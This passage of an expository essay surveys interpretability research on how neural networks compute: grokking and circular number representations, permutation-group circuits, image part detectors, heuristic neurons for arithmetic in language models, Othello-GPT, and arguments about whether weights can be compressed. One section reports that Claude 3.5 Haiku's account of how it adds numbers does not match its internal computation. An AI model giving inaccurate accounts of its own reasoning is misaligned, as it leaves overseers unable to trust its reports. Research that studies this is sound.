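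Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could also track the method as it developed. At each stage of training, they checked how well the network would do with only those frequencies and how well it would do without them. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized answers. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied increasingly on the circles, even though its loss on unseen sums barely changed. Its accuracy on unseen sums jumped only after that, as it shed the memorized answers.

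The network already had the training sums right, so something other than accuracy must have pushed it toward the new method. Nanda and colleagues trace the change to weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Under weight decay, a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the training error. This favored the circular method, which needed smaller weights than memorizing the answers did. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar pressure never switched to the circular method.

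In this case, the preference for a simple solution came from a setting the researchers chose. Small weights are not the same as a short program, although this network had both. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes another way to favor a simple solution, which is to restrict the network's design so that it has less freedom to memorize and can move to the circular method sooner.

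### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that networks trained on the same task often end up with different methods. If training led to the simplest program that fits, their methods should be similar. They trained networks on addition modulo 59 and varied the role of attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each input contributes to the next step. Networks with strong attention seemed to add angles in the way just described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, while those with weak attention used another method, the Pizza.

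An ordinary 12-hour clock shows how the Pizza works. To add 10 and 3, the algorithm finds the midpoint of the straight line between those numbers on the dial. Seen from the center, that point lies 15 degrees clockwise from 12. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1, which is the right answer. The Pizza is easier than the Clock for the simple layers of a network because it needs averages and absolute values instead of multiplication.

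The Pizza has a weakness, though. If the two numbers are on opposite sides of the dial, such as 1 and 7, the halfway point is the center and has no direction. The score for an answer c on one circle shows the problem:

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor shrinks toward zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle, which weakens the signal. Using several circles reduces this problem, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one Pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while a Clock network with three circles got 100%.

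Both methods are algorithms, so this result is compatible with the hypothesis. But most of the networks used neither method in a recognizable form, which fits the hypothesis less well. Among networks with perfect accuracy on unseen sums, only 34% of those with one layer and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others arranged them along lines or in three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later detailed analysis. Their standard for a clean circle was strict, so some of these networks may have used slightly distorted circles.

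Newer work suggests there is less variety. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of networks and examined a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both had the same pattern in their first layer of neurons, a disc of averaged positions like the Pizza's. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, does not arise in practice. A network that received the two numbers side by side instead formed a doughnut-shaped surface, which becomes the disc when flattened. In networks with two or three layers, they found discs or doughnuts early on and circles later.

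McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza networks both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, such as 19, 27 and 35 in the earlier example, and circles with different spacings share only one strong candidate.

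I would not treat every step of the original explanation as settled, then.

Researchers agree that these networks place numbers on circles and combine several frequencies, but they disagree about how the first layer combines the two inputs.

### Multiplying permutations

A related dispute concerns a harder task, combining permutations. A permutation is a way of reordering a set of objects, and five objects have 120 of them. Carrying out one permutation and then another has the same effect as a single permutation, so the results for every pair fill a "multiplication table" with 14,400 entries. Mathematicians call a system like this a group. Clock addition is a simpler example, but with permutations the order of the two inputs matters.

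Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks trained on this task turn each permutation into a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiply the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and concluded instead that each neuron sorts permutations into classes called cosets, for example by which object ends up in a certain position. A typical neuron responds when the answer is not in a particular class. The 25 combinations of object and position are together enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

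Stander and colleagues found this sorting in more than 99% of the neurons they checked. In 126 of 128 networks, removing the neurons that didn't fit the pattern left accuracy unchanged. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case that tracks whether a permutation is odd or even. The two teams thus identified different algorithms in the same tiny networks, even though mathematicians understand the task completely.

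Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both teams had noticed something real about individual neurons but hadn't fully explained how the neurons work together. They propose that the matrices rearrange a small set of points in space, and that this explains both the matrices and the classes.

Wu and colleagues also devised a demanding test of such explanations, based on the idea that anyone who understands a network's method should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. They turned each explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and ran it on 100 networks. The program based on their own explanation took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every pair. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but gave no guarantee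 for roughly half. The program based on the coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of them.

A failed guarantee doesn't prove an explanation wrong, because the calculation may have been too cautious. But Wu and colleagues also repeated some of Stander and colleagues' experiments on a network that could not have used the coset method, and the results again appeared to support that method. Passing an intervention test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The three teams disagree about which algorithm these networks use, but none thinks the networks look up their answers. For about half of the networks, even the best explanation is incomplete.

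Mathematical proofs now explain part of how training arrives at such methods. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two-layer networks that learn clock addition. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and one comes to dominate during training. Which one dominates depends on how strong each frequency was at the start and how well it lined up across the layers. A single neuron gives a noisy signal, but combining many neurons cancels the noise, much as in a majority vote.

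*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended part of this result to every finite group. It proved that training drives each neuron toward one of the group's irreducible representations, the basic matrix descriptions from which all the group's other matrix descriptions are built. For clock addition, these correspond to the single-frequency circles. The proof shows how a series of small, smooth adjustments can lead a neuron to settle on one of several distinct options. But it covers only a simplified network trained on the complete table, so it doesn't explain how a network goes from memorizing answers to solving cases it hasn't seen.

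### Part detectors in an image network

Adding and shuffling have known short solutions, so supporters of the hypothesis also look for programs in networks that do messier tasks. Their main example is InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories. It learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled pictures. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues studied what the network's neurons respond to and how they connect.

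Neurons in the early layers respond to edges at particular angles, patches of texture and changes of color. Neurons in later layers respond to curves and corners, and those in still later layers respond to eyes, wheels and windows. The researchers then followed the strongest connections from layer to layer. A neuron that responds to cars takes its input from neurons that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels, and it responds most strongly when these parts are in the right arrangement. A neuron that responds to dog heads takes its input from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues.

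The network also reuses its parts. The same edge detectors help it find wheels, faces and buildings, so it doesn't need a separate set for each of its thousand categories. This fits the definition of a program well, since the network builds complex pieces by combining and reusing simple ones.

The car-detecting circuit in InceptionV1 is weaker evidence that the network's program is compact. Nobody has reduced InceptionV1 to a formula that can replace most of its neurons, as Nanda and colleagues did for a network trained on addition. The rule "wheels below, windows above, so probably a car" is also a heuristic, which works on most photographs of cars but could fail on one taken from underneath. A network could contain thousands of such rules, built from shared parts, without having any short procedure for recognizing objects.

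### High-dimensional inputs and depth

Researchers can read few networks this clearly, so supporters also argue from what networks can do. A black-and-white picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about a million numbers. The universal approximation theorem shows that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function of those numbers if it has enough neurons. But an arbitrary function can require far more neurons than anyone could build.

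Ronald DeVore and colleagues proved in 1989 that this is not just a weakness of one kind of network. For a broad class of methods, the number of adjustable values n needed to approximate every function of a given smoothness grows at least in proportion to

ε^(−d/r)

where ε is the error allowed, d is the number of inputs and r measures how smooth the functions are. With ε = 0.1 and r = 2, this comes to 10 for two inputs and 10 billion for twenty. For a million inputs, it is a 1 followed by 500,000 zeros. Real networks classify large pictures with millions or billions of weights, so the functions they learn can't be arbitrary. They must have some structure that makes them much easier.

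Supporters think this structure is composition. If a reasonably small circuit of logic gates can do a task, so can a reasonably small neural network. They also cite theorems about depth, the number of layers in a network. If composition matters, a network with few layers should struggle because it has less room to build one step on another.

A simple function shows how many fewer neurons a deep network can need than a shallow one. The function takes a number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most one half, the function doubles it. Otherwise, it subtracts the number from 1 and doubles the result. Its graph rises and then falls, like a tent. Each time the function is applied to its own output, the number of straight segments in the graph doubles, so 20 applications produce 1,048,576 segments. A deep network built from a common type of neuron can do this with two neurons in each of 20 layers,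 or 40 in total. A network with one hidden layer of the same type of neuron gains at most one bend per neuron, so it needs 1,048,575.

These arguments rule out the picture of deep learning in which a network fits an arbitrary function by storing values throughout the input space. But they don't show that composition is the only structure that could help, and mathematicians built the examples in the depth theorems to show an advantage for depth. The theorems also cover only what a network could represent, and training may not find it. A tiny program solves the task with the switches, yet when there are many switches the task is notoriously hard for gradient descent, because partial solutions give almost no information about which direction to move.

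### Whether the clean cases are exceptions

The most obvious objection is that researchers have chosen the cases that work. They understand a few small networks in detail, while most large ones seem hard to interpret because a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Supporters of the hypothesis concede that clean examples are rare, but they think the other networks also contain compact algorithms that are harder to read. In their view, strong pressure to keep its weights small forces a small network's algorithm into a readable form, and a larger network's algorithm doesn't have to take that form. They compare the problem to a study in which standard neuroscience methods failed to explain a microprocessor that was certainly running programs.

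Researchers found a dense mixture of all the frequencies in networks trained on multiplication modulo 113, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of mathematical tool. Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3^2 and 27 is 3^3, so their product is 3^5, or 243, which is 17 modulo 113. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent, the network shows a few clean frequencies, as it does for addition, because multiplication modulo 113 becomes addition of exponents modulo 112.

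Still, this success depended on knowing the mathematics of the task in advance, and nobody knows that for conversation or photographs. If clean networks support the hypothesis and messy ones only show that researchers lack the right tools, it is also hard to say what would count against the hypothesis. The messy networks should leave us uncertain about it and can't count as evidence in its favor.

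Supporters acknowledge that the hypothesis isn't yet precise enough to test in general. Programs are discrete, and changing one operation can change everything a program does. But a network's weights vary smoothly, so a network can shift gradually from one method to another, with no obvious point at which the first program becomes the second. Nanda and colleagues' network passed through such a stage, when it used both memorized answers and a method based on circles. A full theory would have to explain how to tell which program a network contains at each point, and why gradient descent should favor the simpler ones.

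The hypothesis's name has also drawn a complaint, because computer scientists have long used "program synthesis" for practical techniques that generate programs from specifications or examples. One of the first techniques that students learn is to list possible programs and try them all. A specialist in the field suggested "program induction" as a better term for learning a program from data. The reply was that "synthesis" suits a process that builds a program up gradually, as gradient descent seems to, and that "induction" suggests only the prediction of sequences. The specialist has the stronger argument, since the established meaning of "synthesis" includes the enumeration that the hypothesis is meant to contrast with gradient descent.

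The same critic thought the central claim, once reworded, was close to obvious, but expected neural networks to resemble living things or programs produced by simulated evolution, which are modular in many ways but also full of odd connections and easy to break. On this view, training should find a fairly simple solution, but usually not the simplest. This weaker claim fits the addition network better than Solomonoff's ideal does, since the network uses five circles and a set of trigonometric identities for a job that takes one line of Python.

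## The view that networks learn many narrow rules

The networks that learned clock addition were trained on nothing else. A language model sees sums only occasionally, among text on other subjects, yet it still learns to do arithmetic. Supporters of the third view think it learns a large number of heuristics, which researchers call a "bag of heuristics", rather than a store of memorized answers or a general procedure. In their view, each heuristic applies to some problems and slightly raises the scores of certain answers, so the answer with the highest score is one that many heuristics favor.

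### The heuristics hypothesis

The strongest form of this view is that neural networks contain only heuristics, and that even a very powerful AI would need nothing else. A heuristic here is a simple function in a small part of the network. For example, one heuristic might add "basketball player" to the information about a person when the text mentions Michael Jordan. Another would be InceptionV1's dog-head detector. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their results.

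Under the hypothesis, a network may plan and search, but its planning and search also consist of heuristics. A network generalizes when it combines its heuristics in ways that never came up in training. Larger models do better mainly because they have more heuristics and more ways to combine them.

Gradient descent gives some reason to expect networks to learn many narrow rules, because it immediately reinforces a rule that helps with only a few of the current examples. Supporters of this view contrast it with evolution, where a random mutation spreads if it helps over a whole lifetime, which favors abilities useful in many situations.

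Unlike the task with the 20 switches, arithmetic allows many small gains of this kind. A model that has learned only that two even numbers have an even sum can rule out half the possible answers when both numbers are even.

A related argument starts from the fixed number of layers in a language model. The model runs through its layers once for each word or piece of a word it writes, so any procedure it completes in a single pass has to be short. On this account, a model resembles an enormous lookup table that stores short procedures instead of answers. Supporters say this fits how models often approach hard problems, trying one strategy after another without using the details of a failure to design the next attempt. That is only an informal impression, and arithmetic provides much better evidence.

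### Arithmetic in language models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =", using numbers from 0 to 300 and the four basic operations, with no worked examples and no extra training. They chose problems whose answers the model writes as a single token, the unit of text it reads and writes. Llama3-8B has a token for every whole number below 1,000. It correctly answered 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions.

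To find the components that mattered, the researchers replaced a component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17, much as Jenner and colleagues did with chess positions. If the component was important, the probability of 158 fell or the probability of 38 rose. The researchers used only problems the model normally solved.

In Llama3-8B, the first layer adds information about each number, such as whether it ends in 8. A few attention heads then copy information about the two numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign, where neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside this circuit with its average over many problems, the model kept about 96% of its performance.

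Only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were necessary, or roughly 3,200 for each operation. There are 90,601 ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 300, so the model can't be using a separate neuron for each pair.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each neuron responded to every pair of numbers, and found five kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | When the neuron responds | Example |
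|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the answer lies in an interval | The answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | The first number is even |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits appear in certain places | A number has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same | The neuron favors 0 as the answer to a subtraction |
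| Several results (division only) | The answer is one of two to four unrelated values | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

A program assigned a neuron to a rule if more than 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most strongly fit the rule. It found at least one rule for 91% of the important neurons. On its own, this is fairly weak evidence, since a rule about even numbers fits half of all problems, and a neuron with only a slight bias toward them would pass.

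The researchers therefore switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time and retested the model on problems it had solved. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the rule covered, and by less on the others. For individual problems, they also switched off neurons from several of the rules that applied. This hurt performance far more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

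The model's mistakes did not come from having too few rules. In a comparison of 50 problems the model solved and 50 it got wrong, the ones it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support.

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, so Nikankin and colleagues could also see when the rules appeared. The rules built up gradually, and the researchers saw no sign of the switch between methods that took place in the clock network. At every stage they tested, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

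On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely. The experiments don't fully support this, because switching off the neurons that produce the answer would also stop an algorithm whose results pass through them.

### One subtraction, worked by rules

The problem 226 − 68 shows how several weak rules can together pick out one number, 158. One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions with answers from 150 to 180. Suppose three other rules of kinds the researchers found also apply: the answer is even, ends in 8, and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

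| Rules applied so far | Answers that fit |
|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers |
| Even | 16 numbers |
| Ends in 8 | 158, 168, 178 |
| Remainder 2 after division by 3 | 158 |

The model adds up scores instead of eliminating answers one by one. Each rule raises the scores of the answers it favors. If each of the four rules adds one point, 158 scores 4 and no other number scores more than 3.

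The example also shows why switching off a rule often leaves the answer unchanged. Without the rule about even numbers, 158 still wins by 3 points to 2, because any number ending in 8 is even. But switching off the rule about the last digit leaves 158 tied with 152, 164, 170 and 176.

These rules reuse information efficiently, but they don't explain the rough subtraction they depend on. A neuron that responds when the *answer* is between 150 and 180 must receive information about the difference between the two numbers, so some rough subtraction has already happened, either in that neuron or before it.

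### Addition on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for that earlier step in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They concluded that all three models use a form of the Clock, the method of adding angles described for the small networks.

They found that the models represent a number by its position on four circles and a straight line. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A circle and the line together form a helix, like a spiral staircase. Each circle takes two coordinates to describe and the line takes one, for a total of nine.

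In the sum 36 + 59, 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees on the circle that repeats every 10, where each step is 36 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. The larger circle would be enough by itself if the model were perfectly precise, but neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. The smaller circles make the last digit much easier to distinguish.

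Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a sum and replacing its representation of the first number with the helix's nine-number description of a different number. They then measured how far the output moved toward the new sum. At the best layer, it moved 86% as far as when they inserted the model's own full representation of the different number. When they used a nine-term polynomial instead, it moved 37% as far. Removing the helix hurt the model's performance about as much as removing the number's whole representation.

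Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads copy the two numbers' helices to the end of the problem, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the answer, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into the model's output. They could not work out exactly how layers 14 to 18 combine the two helices. That step is the actual addition, and it could itself consist of many small rules. They accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use together. The answer's helix also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

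### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025 Anthropic traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method that links a model's internal features into pathways. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, the company's summary, reports that the model uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the answer and one that works out its last digit. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature in the second path that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that makes answers ending in 5 more likely.

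Splitting the work this way avoids carrying. If the rough path can narrow the answer to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, a last digit of 5 leaves only 95. The last-digit path needs 55 combinations of digits if order doesn't matter, and they work for numbers of any size. A full table of sums for pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000 entries, counting both orders.

The method should also produce a particular kind of mistake. If the rough estimate is off and falls between 98 and 107, the result is 105, which is wrong by exactly ten. Llama 3 8B makes broadly similar errors when it adds several numbers. Its wrong answers tend to have a wrong digit, and many are not numerically close to the right answer.

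When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic found no sign that the model had done this. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums. Claude's account is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates, even though the method it describes is correct.

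### Whether the three accounts can all be true

Much of the disagreement comes from describing the same computation at different levels. Nikankin and colleagues studied single neurons, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied patterns spread over many neurons, and Anthropic studied pathways between features. Their accounts of 36 + 59 agree fairly well.

| Fact about the answer | Single neurons | Helix | Pathways |
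|---|---|---|---|
| It is odd | Remainder rule | Circle of 2 | Last-digit path |
| It ends in 5 | Digit-pattern rule | Circle of 10 | Last-digit path |
| It is in the nineties | Range rule | Circle of 100 and line | Rough path |

A 2024 paper, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, supports this reading. It found that slow waves, which take many numbers to repeat, encode the rough size of the answer, while fast waves encode facts such as whether the answer is odd or even. A neuron that follows a fast wave will look like a remainder rule when a researcher plots it alone.

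The experiments also tested GPT-J under different conditions. It got 23% of additions right with numbers up to 300, but 80.5% with numbers up to 99 and extra instructions in the prompt. The model may have used somewhat different methods in the two experiments.

The rules that Nikankin and colleagues looked for include remainders after division by 3, 7 and 11, but none of the helix's four circles repeats at those intervals. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the most important neurons in GPT-J with formulas based on the helix, those neurons kept only about 75% of the performance they gave with their real inputs. The helix therefore explains much of the calculation, but other rules may also contribute.

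The models may well share one representation of numbers and use many narrow rules to read the answer from it. In that case, all three descriptions are largely right. But it can't be true both that there is no algorithm and that the Clock is the whole method.

Transformers can still learn a proper procedure for addition. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small transformer that learned to add numbers with many digits, using a method the researchers verified completely. They then placed it inside a larger untrained network and trained the combination to subtract as well, and the new network reused many of the addition circuits. Both networks were trained only on arithmetic, whereas a general language model has to learn it alongside everything else.

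### The same rules in words and code

Most of the early experiments used bare arithmetic problems, so the rules they found might have worked only for that format. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared that format with word problems and Python code in three Llama models. Accuracy varied widely with the format. The smallest model solved 21% of the multiplications as bare problems, 48% as word problems and 73% as code.

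Even so, many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. The researchers took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the multiplications. Copying the activity of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

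A rule can therefore cover a narrow range of numbers without depending on how the problem is worded. The transfer is only limited evidence of this, because both versions of the problem have the same answer, and the neurons from the successful attempt may already carry information about that answer by that stage. The result shows that the formats share the final steps, but the failure could have come from an earlier step.

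In the same study, an average of only 30.6% of the shared neurons fit exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats, although the overlap was well above chance. If a neuron counts as a range rule in one format and as something else in another, these rule categories may capture only part of what it does. The models studied date from 2024 and have at most 8 billion weights, so it is unclear whether the largest current models work in the same way.

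Deng et al., in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, reached a similar conclusion about how models learn multiplication. Models learn the first and last digits of a product more easily than the middle ones. In 312 × 214 = 66,768, the final 8 depends only on 2 × 4, and a rough estimate of 300 × 200 is enough to get the first 6. The 7 in the middle depends on all six digits of the original numbers. Deng et al. found that models first learn shortcuts that use only a few pieces of the input, then add more complicated ones. An algorithm for long multiplication would treat all the digits the same way.

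### Othello-GPT

Researchers have found another likely bag of heuristics in a network trained on the game Othello rather than on arithmetic. Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player must place each disc so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color.

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million weights. Researchers trained it on lists of random legal moves, such as C4 or D3, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict which moves could legally come next.

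The network nevertheless represented the board internally. Probes could read the state of each square from the network's internal numbers, and linear probes were enough once researchers labeled discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. When researchers edited those numbers to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to moves legal on the new board.

This looked like good evidence for a compact method, since a short program for Othello would calculate the state of the board. But later work on how the network computes the board found many local rules. For example, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron shifts the network toward treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule ignores who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct the error. It also doesn't apply to the same arrangement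 elsewhere on the board.

The network also uses local rules to choose moves. Of the 1,036 arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal, neurons in three of the later layers matched 75% almost perfectly and 91% by a slightly looser standard. Switching off these neurons in the middle of the network usually lowered the probability of the matching move and barely affected the others. The network's top choice is still illegal about once in 10,000 predictions, a mistake a correct program would never make.

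The researchers could not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside these rules. The network's design also limits how it can track the game. A person updates the board after every move, but Othello-GPT works out the full board only in its later layers, and its early layers can't use that result when they process the next move. Many local rules may therefore be close to the best this kind of network can do.

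### Whether a bag of rules is an algorithm

Critics reply that any algorithm looks like a bag of rules if we examine its parts separately. When a chip adds two eight-bit binary numbers, it can work out all the carries at once. A carry reaches a column if some lower column produces one and every column in between passes it on. This takes 36 checks, one for each pair of a starting column and a place its carry could reach. Someone studying the circuit one check at a time might see 36 unrelated heuristics, but a single sentence describes them all, along with the 2,080 checks needed for 64-bit numbers.

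It therefore matters whether a short description generates all the rules. The 1,036 arrangements in Othello can be described as every combination of square, direction and length of trapped line that fits on the board. The network behaves much as if it used this description, but it seems to have learned the cases separately, because its rule about A4 doesn't transfer to other squares and researchers could find no matching neuron for some arrangements.

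A model can also turn narrow rules into a general procedure by writing down intermediate results. To add one column of two long numbers, it needs two rules for each of the 100 pairs of digits, one with a carry and one without. Those 200 rules are enough to add numbers of any length if the model works one column at a time. The experiments on arithmetic tested answers produced in a single step, so they don't show what models can do when they write out their reasoning.

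Tests of GPT-4 on simple codes suggest that written reasoning involves both narrow rules and a general step-by-step method. The codes shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model did particularly well with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, so it had probably learned special rules for that case. It also did better on small shifts than on large ones, as we would expect if it worked through the alphabet step by step and sometimes made a mistake. A supporter of the heuristics hypothesis can reply that each step is itself a heuristic, such as the rule that B follows A. That is reasonable, but it leaves little difference between a set of heuristics and an algorithm.

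A more serious problem is that any computation can be broken down into simple rules if the number of rules is unlimited, so no behavior could count against the hypothesis. Its supporters concede this and defend a narrower claim, that the rules will make networks understandable to people. But a system made of simple parts can still be hard to understand. Every logic gate in a computer is easy to understand, yet we can learn almost nothing about the program it is running from a list of its billions of gates. Simple rules are also the easiest thing for researchers to find, so the known examples may make networks look more like bags of heuristics than they are.

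The hypothesis becomes testable if its supporters set limits in advance, for example on how many rules each rule can depend on or how many layers of rules a network can contain. Arithmetic allows a more direct test. Researchers could derive a short formula from half of the important neurons, use it to predict what the other half do, and then replace all of them with it. If the model still added correctly, including on numbers the researchers had not used, the many rules would be parts of one algorithm. If the formula failed and each neuron needed its own description, the bag of heuristics would be the better account.

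Formulas could replace most of the clock network's neurons, so it passes a test much like this. In GPT-J, formulas preserved only part of the performance, so it falls between the two.

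## The view that some solutions have no short description

A list of simple rules might describe what a network's neurons do even if formulas can't replace them. The fourth view allows for a worse outcome, in which a network computes its answers reliably, including on new cases, but has no summary much shorter than its weights, whether as a formula, a program or a list of rules.

### Programs, algorithms and implementations

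Whether a network contains an algorithm depends partly on how "algorithm" is defined. In *Mathematical Informatics* (2026), the computer scientist Thomas Seiller proposes definitions that distinguish an algorithm from the programs that implement it.

He defines a program as a flowchart for a particular kind of machine. Its points are the stages of the program, including a start and an end, and each arrow between them is labelled with an instruction the machine can perform directly. For a Turing machine, these instructions are moving along the tape, writing a symbol and reading one. An algorithm is a finite flowchart whose arrows are labelled only with the names of operations, such as "take the remainder". A program implements the algorithm if we can build it by replacing each of the algorithm's arrows with a smaller program that performs the named operation.

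Seiller's example is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two numbers. One version divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. For 48 and 18 the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6, the last remainder before zero. The other version uses only subtraction. It subtracts 18 from 48 as often as it can, which also leaves 12, then subtracts 12 from 18, and reaches 6 after five subtractions in total.

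A single program can implement several algorithms. Every program that implements the subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm also implements the remainder version, because repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. The reverse isn't true, since a program could find remainders by long division. An algorithm can also apply to several kinds of object. Euclid described his for whole numbers in one book of the *Elements* and for magnitudes such as line segments in another, and it also works for polynomials. Seiller allows for this by defining an algorithm's operations by the laws they obey.

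So far, these definitions would make every neural network an algorithm, because its weights amount to a list of operations: multiply by this grid of numbers, then by that one. Seiller thinks this misses the point of the word, since an algorithm should be something that people can understand and pass on. He therefore adds a condition on length. Choose a function f for which f(n)/n shrinks to zero as n grows. A program P has an f-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with

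size(A) ≤ f(size(P))

If f is the square root, for example, an algorithm for a million-bit program is f-succinct only if it is at most 1,000 bits long. Seiller shows that the proportion of programs of size n with an f-succinct algorithm tends to zero as n grows.

### Why most strings can't be shortened

The result comes from counting. There are 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, strings of 30 bits. Shortening one by at least 20 bits requires a description of at most 10 bits. Rao (2025) notes in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that there are only 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of length up to k, which comes to 2,047 for 10 bits. Each program produces at most one string, so at most 2,047 of the 30-bit strings, or about one in 524,500, can have a description that short.

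Longer strings are no easier to shorten. For strings of n bits,

share that can lose 20 bits ≤ (2^(n−19) − 1)/2^n < 1/2^19 = 1/524,288

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give a stricter limit of one in 2^20, or about one in a million, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They require each description to mark its own end, which leaves fewer possible descriptions.

The same counting argument applies to Seiller's programs. There are fewer than 2^1,001 algorithms of up to 1,000 bits. If every string of a million bits is a program, fewer than one program in 10^300,000 can have an algorithm that short.

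The count works only if a fixed procedure turns each algorithm into its program. Seiller mentions this condition before the proposition but does not state it there. Without it, a flowchart with a single arrow labeled "do the whole job" would be a very short algorithm for every program, because we could replace the arrow with that program.

Rao applies similar reasoning to explanations of AI systems. He proves that any explanation significantly simpler than a system's shortest program must differ from the system on some inputs. On the clock, for example, plain addition is simpler than the full rule but gives the wrong answer for almost half of the pairs. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it covers only one region of inputs, as plain addition is enough for sums below 113.

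### Trained networks are not typical programs

The counting argument is about programs picked at random, which nobody uses. Almost every number between 0 and 1 has digits that no program can generate, but short programs can generate the digits of π/4 and of practically every other number that people calculate with. Weights picked at random would almost certainly have no short description and do nothing useful. Training selects weights for what they do, and the clock network proves that it can find useful weights that have a short description.

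Seiller concludes that we shouldn't expect succinct algorithms from generic settings of a network's weights, but he leaves open whether trained networks have them.

Weights can also be hard to compress for reasons unrelated to the method. Suppose we add random digits to every weight in the clock network, too far past the decimal point to affect any answer. The exact weights no longer have a short description, but the network still adds with the same circles. The relevant quantity is how far a network can be compressed without losing accuracy, which researchers can measure.

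### A short recipe for a long list of weights

A more direct reason to doubt that weights are incompressible is that they come from running a program, the training code, on some data with a random seed (a number that fixes all the random choices). Anyone with the code, the data and the seed can repeat the training and get exactly the same weights, provided the computer does its arithmetic in the same order. The shortest description of the weights therefore can't be much longer than all three together.

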